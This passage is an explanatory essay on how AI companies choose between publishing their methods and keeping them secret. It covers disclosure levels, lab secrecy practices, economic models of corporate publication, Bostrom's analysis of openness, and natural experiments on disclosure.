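# Open publication and corporate secrecy in AI research: effects on researchers, collaboration and the transfer of knowledge

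## Forms of publication and secrecy in AI research

Companies now do most of the research behind the most capable AI systems, and they decide how much of it to make public. In 2025 industry produced 87 of the 95 AI models that the research group Epoch AI judged notable, and universities working alone produced one, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). During the 2010s many of these companies published much as university departments do. Their researchers posted preprints (papers made public before peer review, usually on the arXiv server) and presented them at conferences that competitors attended. The frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, have since become far more guarded.

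Open publication means releasing a result with enough of its method for outsiders to check it and build on it. Many company releases look like research but leave out too much to meet that standard.

### The ladder of disclosure

A developer can disclose very little about a system or nearly everything. This table lists the options roughly from least to most informative.

| What the developer releases | What outsiders gain |
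|---|---|
| Product demonstration | Evidence that something is possible, on examples the developer picked |
| Benchmark scores | A comparison with other systems on standard tests |
| Technical report without methods | An account of what the system does well and badly |
| Paper with methods | A description from which a skilled team can try to build the system again |
| Code | The exact procedure, including details the authors left out of the prose |
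| Weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | The model itself, to run, probe and alter |
| Training data | The main missing ingredient for repeating the training, and a way to check whether test questions were in it |
| Record of decisions | The reasons for the choices, including what the team tried and dropped |

The third and fourth rungs are easy to confuse because both kinds of document look like scientific papers. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes them explicitly. It lists 17 components that a developer can release and sorts them into three classes. A technical report must help users understand a model's performance and use, but it need not include enough detail to reproduce the model. The top class, called "open science", requires a full research paper on how the model was developed, along with the training data and snapshots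 of the weights from partway through training. None of the 17 components is a record of decisions, though the research paper comes closest to being one.

Many developers release a model's weights but say little about how they produced them, a practice called "open weights". *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, from data sources to the effects of a model in use. Of the five companies whose flagship models had open weights, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 points, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30, below the mean of about 40 for all 13. Code that academics share can also be hard to use. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) cites studies across many fields in which such code was mostly poorly maintained and often did not run.

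Developers withhold different parts of an AI system for different reasons. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, separates the parts that help others copy a model, such as training code and configuration settings, from the parts that help others judge its risks, such as documentation of the data. Developers may withhold the first kind because of competition, intellectual property or fear of misuse. For the second kind, Solaiman lists intellectual property, consent and privacy.

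### A report low on the ladder

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the model only briefly. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4 is a transformer, the neural network design behind most current language models, and that it was trained to predict the next piece of text in public and licensed data, then adjusted using human feedback. The report omits the model's size and other details of its architecture, the hardware, the amount of computation, the construction of the dataset and the training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety as reasons for the omissions but did not say how much weight each carried.

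Most of the remaining pages present results. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated bar exam, around the 90th percentile. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, it scored 86.4%, compared with 70.0% for its predecessor, GPT-3.5.

One passage comes closer to a method. Shortly after the training run began, OpenAI forecast the prediction error that GPT-4 would reach at the end. It did so by training much smaller models, each with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, and fitting a curve to their results:

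L(C) = aC^b + c

Here L is the final error, C is the computation used in training, and c is the error that no amount of computation removes. The forecast was accurate, which is useful to a rival planning an expensive run because it shows that small trials can predict the result of a very large one. But OpenAI plotted computation as a fraction of GPT-4's own, which hides the actual amount, and did not describe the optimisation methods that made the small models a reliable guide. A competitor would still have to work out those methods.

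OpenAI did release the software it used to evaluate models, which is a more open form of publication. It also said it planned to share further technical details with outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

### How companies keep research secret

The usual first control is publication review, a company's internal process for deciding whether staff may release a paper. Reviewers can approve a draft, stop it or ask for cuts, which leave the published paper incomplete. In *Publish or profit*, Hemmadi (2024) described the practice at ServiceNow, a business software firm with a research group in Montreal. The firm is less likely to publish on technology it is building into products, and when it does publish, it replaces its own datasets with public ones. It sometimes files for intellectual property protection before publishing.

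An embargo is a fixed delay between finishing a paper and being allowed to release it. *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind imposed a six-month embargo on certain papers. Rivals see the work later, but the researchers risk losing priority if someone else publishes first.

Researchers can share knowledge in conversation as well as in papers. A non-disclosure agreement is a contract that forbids a person to reveal specified information, whether in writing or in speech, such as during a chat at a conference or an interview for another job. Depending on its terms, it can bind people long after they leave an organization.

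Compartmentalisation limits information within the company to the staff who are judged to need it. OpenAI's version is called "information tenting". Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI thinks it’s being watched*, gives the example of o1, which OpenAI opened only to designated team members during development. McKay, in *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, reports that the policy also restricts which projects staff may discuss in shared office spaces. Both accounts rest on the same Financial Times report and link the stricter controls to OpenAI's belief that the Chinese company DeepSeek had copied its models through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Unlike the other controls, compartmentalisation also cuts off colleagues who might have spotted an error or reused an idea.

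Trade secret law protects valuable information for as long as its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Review procedures, contracts and restricted projects help keep research secret, and a company can also cite them in court as its reasonable steps. A patent instead requires the inventor to publish the invention in return for a temporary monopoly. Trade secret protection has no expiry date, but it ends once the information becomes public, and it doesn't stop a rival from using the same method after finding it independently.

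### What a paper can leave out

Even a paper that describes its methods in full may leave out a lot, and not necessarily for reasons of secrecy. Suppose a paper reports a learning rate of 0.001. The learning rate sets how far each training step shifts the model's weights. If it is too low, training wastes computation, and if it is too high, training can become unstable. Another team can copy the number but cannot tell whether the authors tried 0.002 and it failed, or never tried another value. The team therefore has little information to help it choose a different setting when its own model or hardware needs one.

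Marin, an open research project based at Stanford, explained how it chose the learning rate for its model with 8 billion parameters (weights). The team used 0.001 after running into instability at 0.002, the rate recommended in an earlier paper whose data mixture it had adopted. The engineers added that 0.001 was still about three times the rate for Olmo 2 7B, a comparable open model. Readers can use these details to estimate roughly where training becomes unstable.

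A design rationale consists of the reasons for a design choice, including the alternatives the team tried and rejected. Researchers can establish some of these reasons with an ablation, an experiment that removes or changes one part of a system to measure what that part contributes. The rest come from the project's history, such as what the team had time for, what it copied and what broke. Marin's architects, for example, chose their model's size mainly because it was the largest their reserved computing capacity allowed.

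Tacit knowledge is know-how that people have not written down or cannot fully write down. About 200,000 steps into the same training run, one of the engineers grew worried that the model's error on test text was not falling enough, and the team doubled the length of the periods in which it lowered the learning rate. Some of the errors then dropped markedly and others rose. The engineer wrote down both the worry and the change, but it is much harder to write down why an experienced person finds one curve worrying and another normal.

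Design rationale and tacit knowledge overlap, because a rationale that nobody has recorded is tacit. A company could release its design rationale immediately if it had kept notes, but the feel for a training curve probably passes between people who work together, or moves when one of them changes jobs.

In *Stanford's Marin foundation model*, Kilaru and Hall (2025) call Marin an "open lab" that shares its experiments and training logs along with the code, data and model. That puts it at the most open level of publication. But the team wrote its retrospective after the training run and warned that it might contain small inaccuracies.

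### How the field became more closed

In the mid-2010s, large American technology firms hired many of the academics who had made the early breakthroughs in machine learning. The firms offered higher pay and promised the new staff that they could go on publishing (Albergotti, 2024, *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation*). Apple was the well-known exception, barring its researchers from publishing until late 2016. The most consequential product of the arrangement was the transformer design, which Google researchers published in June 2017. OpenAI, a competitor, built its language models on it.

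OpenAI started in December 2015 as a non-profit committed to openness. OpenAI (2015) announced that its researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish" papers, blog posts or code, and that it would share any patents with the world.

The first prominent retreat from open publication came in February 2019, when OpenAI withheld the full weights, dataset and training code of GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. It released a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) gave the risk of misuse, such as automated spam and fake news, as the reason. It also quoted OpenAI's 2018 charter, which predicted that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". OpenAI then released larger versions over several months while it and its partners studied the effects, an approach it called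 staged release. It released the full model in November 2019 and reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

Withholding GPT-2's weights did not stop others from replicating the model. *How to Share Dangerous AI* reports that by August two graduate students at Brown University, neither with a background in language modelling, had replicated it, and that OpenAI knew of five other groups that had done the same. OpenAI had expected this, and its stated aim was to limit who could replicate the model at first and to give the field time for discussion.

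AI companies began restricting access to their models before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, the event to which the closing of the field is commonly dated. Solaiman sorted prominent systems from 2018 to 2022 by how their developers first released them, and found that restricted access became more common after GPT-2, especially for the larger language models from big companies. These companies still published papers. DeepMind didn't release its Gopher model in 2021, for example, but published a long paper about it. Richard Socher, the chief executive of the AI company You.com, told Hemmadi that before ChatGPT "everyone was publishing, in all the major labs, all the time". ChatGPT showed how much money companies could make by selling access to a model, and after it they began to withhold their methods as well, as in the GPT-4 report, which came out within four months.

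Albergotti reported that by February 2024 top AI firms were asking staff to keep their accomplishments secret and in some cases to stop publishing papers altogether. Albergotti did not name the firms that asked staff to stop publishing. Anthropic said that it published all its safety research but held back findings on capabilities for competitive reasons. Daniel Zhang of Stanford HAI said that big technology companies still published many papers, but that these were less likely to reveal how the most advanced models worked.

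Later figures also suggest a decline in openness, though an uneven one. The average score in the transparency index of Wan and colleagues rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025. Part of that fall may be due to changes in the index, since the team rewrote the indicators and added companies for 2025. Those changes less easily explain reversals by individual companies. AI21 Labs disclosed the computation behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025, although it was among the top scorers that year. Stanford HAI reports that developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code and made the code open source for four. In 2020, about as many models had open-source training code as were released without it.

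### What is in dispute

Nobody seriously disputes that the frontier labs disclose less than they did. The disagreement is about consequences, and it comes down to three questions.

Secrecy can affect both researchers' careers and the progress of the field, because scientists build reputations on work that others can read, and later work builds on earlier work. Sara Hooker, then head of the research arm of the AI company Cohere, told Hemmadi that models that handle images as well as text appeared after the labs had begun to share less, and that open models trailed proprietary ones by more in that area than in text-only models. The wider gap is consistent with secrecy slowing the progress of open models, though the price of computing power and image data could also explain it.

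If the most important knowledge is tacit, or lies in the reasons for design choices, which papers rarely include, then a ban on papers withholds less than it seems to, and lifting the ban would also restore less.

A company that keeps its methods closed gains a lead over rivals that lasts until they catch up, which for GPT-2 took about six months. The losses are less visible. Nicolas Chapados, who runs ServiceNow's research group, values the group partly because it shows customers and potential recruits that the firm is serious about AI. Hooker said that some of Cohere's own advances could not have happened without open collaboration. Both had an interest in defending research budgets, so their statements alone are not enough to establish how large those losses are.

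## Economic theory of when a firm publishes its methods

Economists have long found corporate publication puzzling, because a firm that pays for research and publishes it lets rivals use the result for free. In most explanations, the firm weighs some benefit of publishing, such as easier hiring, against the lead it gives up. Its choice depends heavily on how soon rivals would have found the method anyway.

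### Two ways of paying for research

The economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David explained the difference between open and secret research by how each rewards researchers. Dasgupta and David (1985), in *Information Disclosure and the Economics of Science and Technology*, described scientists as adding to a stock of knowledge that everyone can use, and technologists as pursuing the income that private owners draw from discoveries. They developed the idea in a 1994 paper, which AcaWiki summarizes in *Toward a new economics of science*. According to that summary, the credit for a scientific discovery goes to whoever publishes it first. Under this "priority" rule, a scientist who keeps a result secret earns nothing for it and may lose it to someone else, while a technology firm earns its return by keeping others out.

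A firm could also try to sell what it knows. *On Institutions That Produce and Disseminate Knowledge* (Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues, 1996) describes an obstacle that Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962. Buyers need to know a method before they can judge its price, and once they know it, the seller cannot easily stop them from using it. The difficulty is greatest for fundamental research, which may have uses in fields the seller knows nothing about.

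The corporate AI laboratories of the 2010s hired academics, whose reputations depended on being first to publish a discovery, into companies whose profits depended on exclusivity. *Contracting Over the Disclosure of Scientific Knowledge* (Gans, Murray and Stern, 2013) models this kind of tension between a firm and its scientists, who have a "taste for science" and want to disclose results that the firm might prefer to keep secret.

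### What a firm gains by publishing

*Why do firms publish?* (Rotolo, Camerani and colleagues, 2022) reviews 164 studies and sorts firms' incentives to publish into five groups: access to outside knowledge and resources, hiring and keeping researchers, intellectual property strategy, reputation, and support for selling products.

Hiring is probably the most direct of these reasons to publish in AI. Papers let researchers show other employers what they can do. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the best-known analysis of openness in AI, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests that this motive is probably strongest among the most capable young researchers, who have the most to gain. A firm that forbids papers must pay more to hire the same people or settle for others. Economists have used job offers to try to measure how much less salary researchers will accept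 in return for permission to publish.

Philippe Aghion, Mathias Dewatripont and Jeremy Stein (2008) analysed a similar discount in *Academic Freedom, Private-Sector Focus, and the Process of Innovation*. In their model, scientists value choosing their own projects. Universities let them choose and can therefore pay them less, while firms pay more and direct them to the work most likely to make money. A product requires a chain of discoveries. Undirected research at lower wages is the better value early in the chain, when the payoff is distant and uncertain, but direction becomes worth the higher wages as the work nears a product. The model is about control over projects, but similar reasoning applies to papers: a firm has most reason to allow them while a line of research is far from the market. This fits the history of language models, which companies discussed freely until the models began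 to sell well.

Papers also help a firm's researchers learn from outsiders. Hicks (1995) argued in *Published Papers, Tacit Competencies and Corporate Management* that research organisations barter technical knowledge and need a technical reputation to take part. A paper builds that reputation and signals that its authors have tacit knowledge beyond what they printed. The firm still decides what to print, so it can hold back commercially important details. Investors respond to papers too. IESE Insight describes research in which firms that lost coverage by stock analysts published more scientific papers, which brought them more news coverage and online searches.

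Another explanation starts from absorptive capacity, a firm's ability to understand and use research done elsewhere. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, argued that a firm builds this ability largely by doing research of its own, because people learn most easily when new material relates to what they already know. In symbols, their model of a firm's technical knowledge K amounts to

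K = R + a(R) × (S + E)

Here R is what the firm learns from its own research, S is the knowledge that spills over from competitors, and E is knowledge from universities and other outside sources. The firm can absorb a share a(R) of S and E, and this share rises with R. A firm that cuts its research therefore learns less from others as well as from its own work.

Economists traditionally expected spillovers to discourage research, since a firm profits less from findings that rivals can copy. Cohen and Levinthal proposed an opposing incentive, which is that a firm gains more from being able to use competitors' knowledge when more of that knowledge spills over. They tested the idea with data on research spending from 1975 to 1977 in 1,719 business units of 318 American manufacturing firms. Spillovers discouraged research spending less strongly in industries that relied on basic science, where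 outside findings are harder to absorb. In chemicals and electrical equipment, spending was higher where more knowledge spilled over, although this result fell just short of statistical significance under one estimation method.

Absorptive capacity explains why a firm does research even though the results leak, but it doesn't fully explain why a firm would publish, since a secretive lab can still read everyone else's papers. The two are probably linked through staff, because people who are good enough to absorb outside work often want to publish their own, and those with something to offer do better in the barter Hicks describes. Both effects weaken once the leading competitors stop publishing, because there is less to absorb or trade.

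Outsiders may also improve what a firm releases. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) treats the release of a language model as a choice between faster technical progress, with help from outside developers, and immediate revenue from selling access. The theory predicts that owners with a medium share of the applications that could use the model are the most likely to release it. A firm with a small share has few products that would benefit from improvements, so it prefers the revenue. A firm with nearly all the applications would have such large resources that outside help would add little. Language models have so many uses that even the largest technology companies own only a modest share of the applications, which may be why some of them give models away. In Habibi's data, these companies were about 20% more likely than other for-profit developers to release a model openly, other things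 equal. Habibi also found that research activity among language-model researchers rose after Meta released its LLaMA model. These results concern released models, though, which outsiders can start modifying straight away, whereas they must first rebuild a method from a paper.

If enough outsiders adopt a firm's method, it can become a standard. This is most valuable to a firm that sells something else that becomes more valuable as the method spreads, such as computing power or technical support. When Google released TensorFlow, its software for building neural networks, students and other companies could learn to work the way Google did. Publishing a method first can also prevent a rival from patenting it later, because patents cover only new inventions. Rotolo and colleagues call this defensive publishing.

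### The lead that rivals gain

The main disadvantage of publishing a method is that it shortens the time the firm has the method to itself. Even with a complete paper, rivals need time to get the method working. Rivals with strong absorptive capacity (the ability to understand and use outside research) need less time, and a frontier lab's closest competitors employ people with much the same training as its own staff.

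Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2020), in *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research*, studied how rivals' use of a firm's science affects the amount of research it does. They examined 800,000 publications by American public firms from 1980 to 2015, using patent citations to see who drew on the science. Firms produced more research when their own inventions drew on it and less when rivals' inventions did. Over the period, citations to corporate science rose faster in rivals' patents than in the firms' own. In the version published a year later, they concluded that firms are likely to shift spending from research towards development as they become more sensitive to rivals' use of their science.

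They measured research by counting publications, which makes the result harder to apply to AI. A firm worried about rivals can do less research, or do the same research and publish less of it, and either choice reduces the number of papers. Frontier labs have mostly done the latter. The study therefore supports the claim that spillovers to rivals discourage publication, but it is weaker evidence that they discourage research itself.

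Rivals may also gain less from papers than this account assumes. *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2023) found that firms responded little or not at all to advances in abstract public knowledge by themselves, but that people trained at universities did help firms innovate. If the same holds in AI, a departing employee may pass more knowledge to rivals than a paper does. But the finding may not carry over, because a firm's paper on how to train a language model is much closer to its competitors' daily work than most university science is.

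### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A firm develops one important method a year, and each month of exclusive use is worth $2 million. Rivals would take 12 months to find the method on their own, but only 2 months to get it working from a paper. The firm's researchers together accept $10 million a year less in pay if they are free to publish.

If the firm publishes immediately, rivals have the method after 2 months instead of 12. The firm gives up 10 months of exclusive use, worth $20 million, to save $10 million in pay, so secrecy is better. If it publishes after a six-month embargo, rivals have the method after 8 months, and the firm gives up only 4 months of exclusive use, worth $8 million. Delayed publication is then worth $2 million more than secrecy, provided researchers value a delayed paper as much as a prompt one.

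If rivals would instead discover the method independently in 5 months, immediate publication would shorten the firm's exclusive use by only 3 months. The firm would lose $6 million from this but still end up $4 million better off than if it kept the method secret.

| Rivals' time alone | Policy | Exclusive use lost | Pay saved | Gain over secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | Publish at once | $20m | $10m | −$10m |
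| 12 months | Publish after 6 months | $8m | $10m | +$2m |
| 5 months | Publish at once | $6m | $10m | +$4m |

The general rule is

gain = P − v × max(0, T − E − C)

where P is the pay saved, v the value of a month's exclusive use, T the time rivals need alone, E the length of the embargo and C the time rivals need to copy from a paper. Taken literally, the formula always favours a long embargo. In the five-month case a six-month embargo would cost the firm nothing, because rivals would already have the method when the paper came out.

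The formula leaves out the credit researchers get for publishing first. A rival that finds the method in month 5 may publish it before the embargo ends, and the firm's researchers would then lose credit for work they finished first. They would have little reason to accept lower pay in exchange for a delayed right to publish. If the delay cut the pay saving from $10 million to less than $4 million, immediate publication would be better for the firm than the embargo. In the 12-month case, the six-month embargo also stops being worthwhile if the loss of credit cuts the pay saving below $8 million.

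The example also omits the value of outside improvements, which would favour publishing, and the chance that a paper helps competitors who would never have found the method, which would favour secrecy. The firm doesn't know T when it decides, and staff who leave for rivals can shorten it whatever the firm does. The value of exclusive use also changes with the market. If it rose to $20 million a month while the pay saving stayed the same, losing one month of exclusive use would cost twice the firm's yearly pay saving. This may be the simplest explanation of why labs became more secretive once their models earned large revenues, even though their researchers probably wanted to publish as much as before.

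### When every firm would gain from openness

The firm in the example considers only its own lead and payroll. Its paper would also save other firms work, and their papers would do the same for it.

Suppose there are five firms like the one in the 12-month case, each of which takes a net loss of $10 million if it publishes immediately, and that each firm's paper is worth $4 million to each of the other four. If all five publish, each gains $16 million from the others' papers and loses $10 million on its own, which leaves it $6 million better off than if all had kept their methods secret. But a firm that keeps its methods secret while the others publish gains the full $16 million. Whatever the others do, each firm is $10 million better off not publishing, so none of them publishes and each forgoes the $6 million.

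VoxEU describes a prisoner's dilemma between two scientists who are deciding whether to share data or a cell line. Both would do better if both shared, but each fears helping the other solve the research problem first. They share only if they expect to face the same choice often.

The same applies to firms. Suppose all five firms publish, and each will stop for good if any of them goes secret. A firm that goes secret gets $16 million that year and nothing afterwards. Staying open is worth $6 million / (1 − d), where d is the value today of a dollar due in a year. This is at least $16 million when d is 0.625 or more. Most businesses value next year's money more highly than that, so openness should last among firms that expect to compete for many years.

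Two features of frontier AI make such an arrangement fragile. Firms cannot easily tell when a rival is holding back a method. And a firm that expects the next few advances to settle the contest has little reason to fear what others will do later, which means a lower d in the formula. Firms in other industries have kept up open exchange, at least for a time. Habibi cites the ironmakers of Britain's Cleveland district, who freely shared improvements in blast furnace design in the 19th century. Such cases often involved smaller firms that could afford little research of their own, so each had a lot to learn from the others.

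Mutual openness can leave every firm worse off. If the firms that read the papers gain mainly by taking customers from the publisher, the papers may add too little value to cover the losses. In the example, if each paper were worth $2 million to each of the other firms instead of $4 million, every firm would be $2 million worse off if all published than if all kept their methods secret. Customers might still benefit from the stronger competition, but the firms would have no reason to agree to publish.

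A firm far ahead of its rivals also has less to learn from their papers than they have from its papers. Habibi found that developers were 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to release a model openly when their lead over the best open model was 10 points larger on a 100-point benchmark. There is no conflict to resolve when rivals would need only 5 months to reach the same result alone, because the saving on pay is then enough to make each firm publish regardless of what the others do.

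### Bostrom on short-run and long-run effects

In a 2017 paper, Bostrom asked whether openness is good for the world, leaving aside whether it suits a particular lab. He used "openness" to mean the prompt release of source code and the free publication of algorithms and ideas.

Bostrom expected openness to spread existing techniques faster in the short run, with modest benefits because so much was already public. Over a period long enough for new research to reach the market, the effect depends on whether all developers are forced to publish or a single lab chooses to. A rule that forced all developers to publish might reduce their profits and therefore their research, but it would also prevent duplicated work, so Bostrom considered the net effect on progress ambiguous. If a single lab chooses to be more open than its commercial interest requires, other firms keep their incentives to innovate,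 and Bostrom thought progress would probably speed up. In one economic model, however, free innovations crowd out so much commercial research that growth falls.

The long-run analysis, which concerns AI at or above human level, is less favourable to openness. If all developers have the same algorithms, they differ only in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the lead at the end of the race. Bostrom gives the example of a completed system that needs another six months of work to make it controllable. A developer with a long lead can do this work and stay ahead. In a close race, a developer that stops to do it may be overtaken by a less careful one, and the more competitors there are, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without safeguards. Competition also discourages safety measures that make a system slower or less capable.

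In the long run, openness also makes it less likely that one small group will monopolise the benefits of advanced AI, and it lets outside researchers look for dangers. Bostrom suggested that outside criticism may help work on safety more than work on performance, because developers get less objective feedback on safety and can deceive themselves about it more easily.

A footnote to Bostrom's paper models how secrecy affects small groups, though he calls the model too simple to be realistic. In the model, each researcher comes up with any given key idea at a rate of r per year. Over y years, one researcher finds that idea with probability p = 1 − e^(−ry), and a group of n researchers finds it with probability q = 1 − e^(−rny). If a working system needs k such ideas, the group is (q/p)^k times as likely as the lone researcher to find them all.

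With invented values of r = 0.1, one year and ten researchers, the group is about 6.6 times as likely as a lone researcher to find a single idea. If the system needs three ideas and everyone works in secret, the group is about 290 times as likely to find all three. If others have already published two of them, the ratio returns to 6.6. In this model, secrecy favours large organisations far more than their size alone would suggest.

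Bostrom thought that sharing safety techniques seemed clearly good, as long as it did not reveal too much else, and he generally welcomed openness about a lab's goals and governance. He was more doubtful about openness on capabilities. It would help governments and the public to prepare, but he cited a model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in which knowing how far along rivals are makes the race more dangerous, even if nobody learns how their systems work. That counts against the idea that labs would race less if they could see one another's progress.

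The main opposing argument came from those who feared concentrated power. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued that the best protection against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible. Bostrom answered that many AI systems would not necessarily keep one another in check, especially if open development led them to share the same design and flaws. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, responded to an early version of Bostrom's paper and to the wider debate. She called the fear of concentrated power justified but, much as Bostrom did, considered openness separately for each aspect of AI development.

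The racing argument also depends on how much of a lab's lead comes from methods that others can learn from a paper. If the lead rests mostly on computing power or tacit knowledge, publishing tightens the race less than Bostrom feared, and secrecy adds less time for safety work.

Bostrom also considered a lab that starts open and closes later. Methods published early would probably have spread anyway by the time advanced AI arrived, so the lab could benefit from openness and lose little in the long run. But because the lab can stop publishing at any time, its early openness doesn't guarantee that it will share the eventual gains. OpenAI later followed this path. It promised in 2015 to encourage its researchers to publish, but its 2023 GPT-4 report withheld details of the model's architecture and training.

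## Experiments and natural experiments on disclosure

In theory, disclosure saves later researchers from repeating work but weakens the reward for doing the work first. Researchers can't tell which effect is larger just by looking at what companies publish, because companies choose what to release. If later research builds more on published methods, the reason may be that those methods were better.

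Researchers can get round this problem by randomly assigning who sees what in an experiment. They can also study an event that opened or closed access to some discoveries but not to similar ones, which economists call a natural experiment. The studies that come closest to isolating the effect of disclosure concern a programming contest, wartime patents, laboratory mice and the human genome. None is about AI companies, and some apply to AI better than others.

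### A contest with open and closed groups

Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, ran a two-week contest on TopCoder, an online platform where programmers compete for prizes. The task, from Harvard Medical School, was to write a program that identifies the gene segments behind each of 100,000 genetic sequences. Automatic tests scored every submission for accuracy and speed, so participants could see their score and try again.

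The 733 people who signed up came from 69 countries, and a little under half were professionals. Boudreau and Lakhani ranked them by skill ratings from past contests, divided the ranked list into threes and randomly assigned one person from each three to each group. In the final-disclosure group, participants could see one another's scores and rankings during the contest, but not one another's code until it ended. In the early-disclosure group, everyone could open a rival's code as soon as the rival submitted it. The mixed group kept code private for the first week and shared all of it in the second.

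Each group competed for $1,000 a week. With final disclosure, the people who wrote the five best programs received all of the money. With early disclosure, they received half, and the other half went to people whose earlier code the winners said they had used.

| | Final disclosure | Mixed | Early disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| People assigned | 245 | 244 | 244 |
| People who submitted a program | 46 | 43 | 33 |
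| Programs submitted | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Different approaches tried | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Top final score (out of 100) | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Score at the 90th percentile | 47 | 61 | 94 |
| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

Early disclosure discouraged effort. Only 14% of the early-disclosure group submitted anything, against 19% with final disclosure, and those who did submitted about three programs each instead of seven. They also reported working 10 hours instead of 14, though only 60% of participants answered that question. Hours are probably a better guide to effort than submissions, because someone who can read a rival's failed attempt has less need to submit the same idea. Part of the fall in submissions may therefore reflect work that sharing made unnecessary.

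The best programs were nevertheless much better with early disclosure. Of the 33 people who submitted, 30 read other people's code, and they opened 34 programs each on average. They did most of this reading in the first week. Participants' scores then rose together and stayed close to the best score so far, whereas with final disclosure they went up and down with no common pattern.

These gains went to the higher-scoring participants. The median score was slightly lower with early disclosure than with final disclosure, so access to good code did not raise everyone's score. Some participants may have lacked the skill to improve on the code they read, and others may have given up once they saw how far ahead their rivals were.

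### Better solutions from a narrower search

Boudreau and Lakhani also measured how widely each group searched for solutions. Three specialists recorded which of ten basic techniques each program used, and each distinct combination counted as one approach. The early-disclosure group tried 19 approaches, 30% fewer than the 27 in the final-disclosure group.

That figure alone is weak evidence that sharing narrowed the search, because a group that submits fewer programs will usually try fewer approaches. Measured per submission, the early-disclosure group actually tried more of them. The way submissions clustered is more convincing. Boudreau and Lakhani used the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of each approach's share of all submissions:

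H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The index was 0.099 with final disclosure and 0.149 with early disclosure. A value of 0.099 is equivalent to submissions spread evenly over about ten approaches, and 0.149 to about seven. Every program in the early-disclosure group used an approach whose best score anywhere in the experiment was above the median. Participants in that group could see which approaches worked and mostly improved on them.

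This is a trade-off between reuse and variety. Reuse is efficient if someone has already tried the best approach, as in this contest. If the best approach looks poor at first, a group that shares everything early may settle on a worse one and never find the best one. Boudreau and Lakhani raised this danger, but a contest that happened to converge on a very good solution couldn't show how often it occurs.

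Boudreau and Lakhani ran only one contest under each set of rules. Participants who read one another's code do not produce independent results, so a single excellent early program could have raised the scores of the whole early-disclosure group. The mixed group makes a fluke less likely, because it fell between the other two on entry, submissions, approaches and top score. The researchers cautioned against expecting early disclosure to produce better solutions elsewhere, and put more weight on the trade-offs.

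The final-disclosure group resembles AI companies that publish benchmark scores but withhold their methods, since participants knew who was ahead but not why. The narrowing of search probably carries over to AI wherever many teams compete on the same benchmark. The size of the gain from sharing is harder to apply to AI. Participants in the contest got working code with one click and could run it on an ordinary computer, whereas a paper on training a language model gives a rival much less, and trying out the method can be very expensive. Sharing may also reduce effort less in a company, where researchers draw a salary whether or not a rival uses their idea.

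### Secrecy orders in the Second World War

During World War II, the US patent office could order inventors to keep their inventions secret. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) uses these orders to study how secrecy affected firms and later inventions.

An order suspended the patent application and forbade the inventor to disclose the invention, with penalties of up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. Inventors could offer the invention to the government, but they had no right of appeal. Officials issued more than 11,000 orders, about one for every 25 patent applications, on subjects that included radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. On 30 November 1945 they cancelled nearly all the remaining orders at once. Most of the exceptions concerned nuclear energy, and Gross excluded the atomic bomb project's patents.

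A direct comparison of secret and ordinary patents would be misleading, because officials chose the more important inventions for secrecy. Over the long run, secret patents received more than 1.5 times as many citations from later patents as typical patents of the same type and year. Gross therefore used different comparisons for firms and for inventions.

To study firms, Gross selected patent holders that had patented before 1940 and had received at least one secrecy order. Gross then compared firms that had most of their wartime applications made secret with firms that had only a small share made secret, looking at how each group's patenting changed from before the war to after it.

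To study how secrecy affected later inventions, Gross used the fact that most of the secrecy orders ended at the same time. An application filed in 1940 could therefore stay secret for five years, but one filed in mid-1945 for only a few months. Gross compared secret patents with others of the same technical class and filing year, including patents that officials had considered for secrecy and cleared. If secrecy itself holds back follow-on work, secret patents should have less of it than the comparison patents, and the gap should be larger for 1940 filings than for 1945 filings.

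This comparison would fail if officials had become stricter about which inventions to keep secret, since the later secret patents would then have been more important. Gross found little sign of that. Officials ordered secrecy for a growing share of the patents they considered, from about 25% in 1941 to 40% in 1945. If this means they became less strict, the study would understate the effect of secrecy.

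### What secrecy did to firms and later inventions

Firms moved away from fields in which they had received many secrecy orders. The estimates imply that, after allowing for pre-war records, a firm whose wartime applications in a field were all made secret was 27 percentage points less likely to patent in that field in 1946–1950 than a firm with almost none made secret. The gap was still about 25 points in 1956–1960, more than a decade after the orders ended.

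Small firms, which Gross defined as those with fewer than 20 patents before 1940, reacted most, with a gap of 67 points in the first five years after the war. Gross found no statistically significant change among large firms or among firms with research contracts from the government's wartime science agency. Contractors had a customer for their secret inventions, and large firms could more easily move their researchers to other work.

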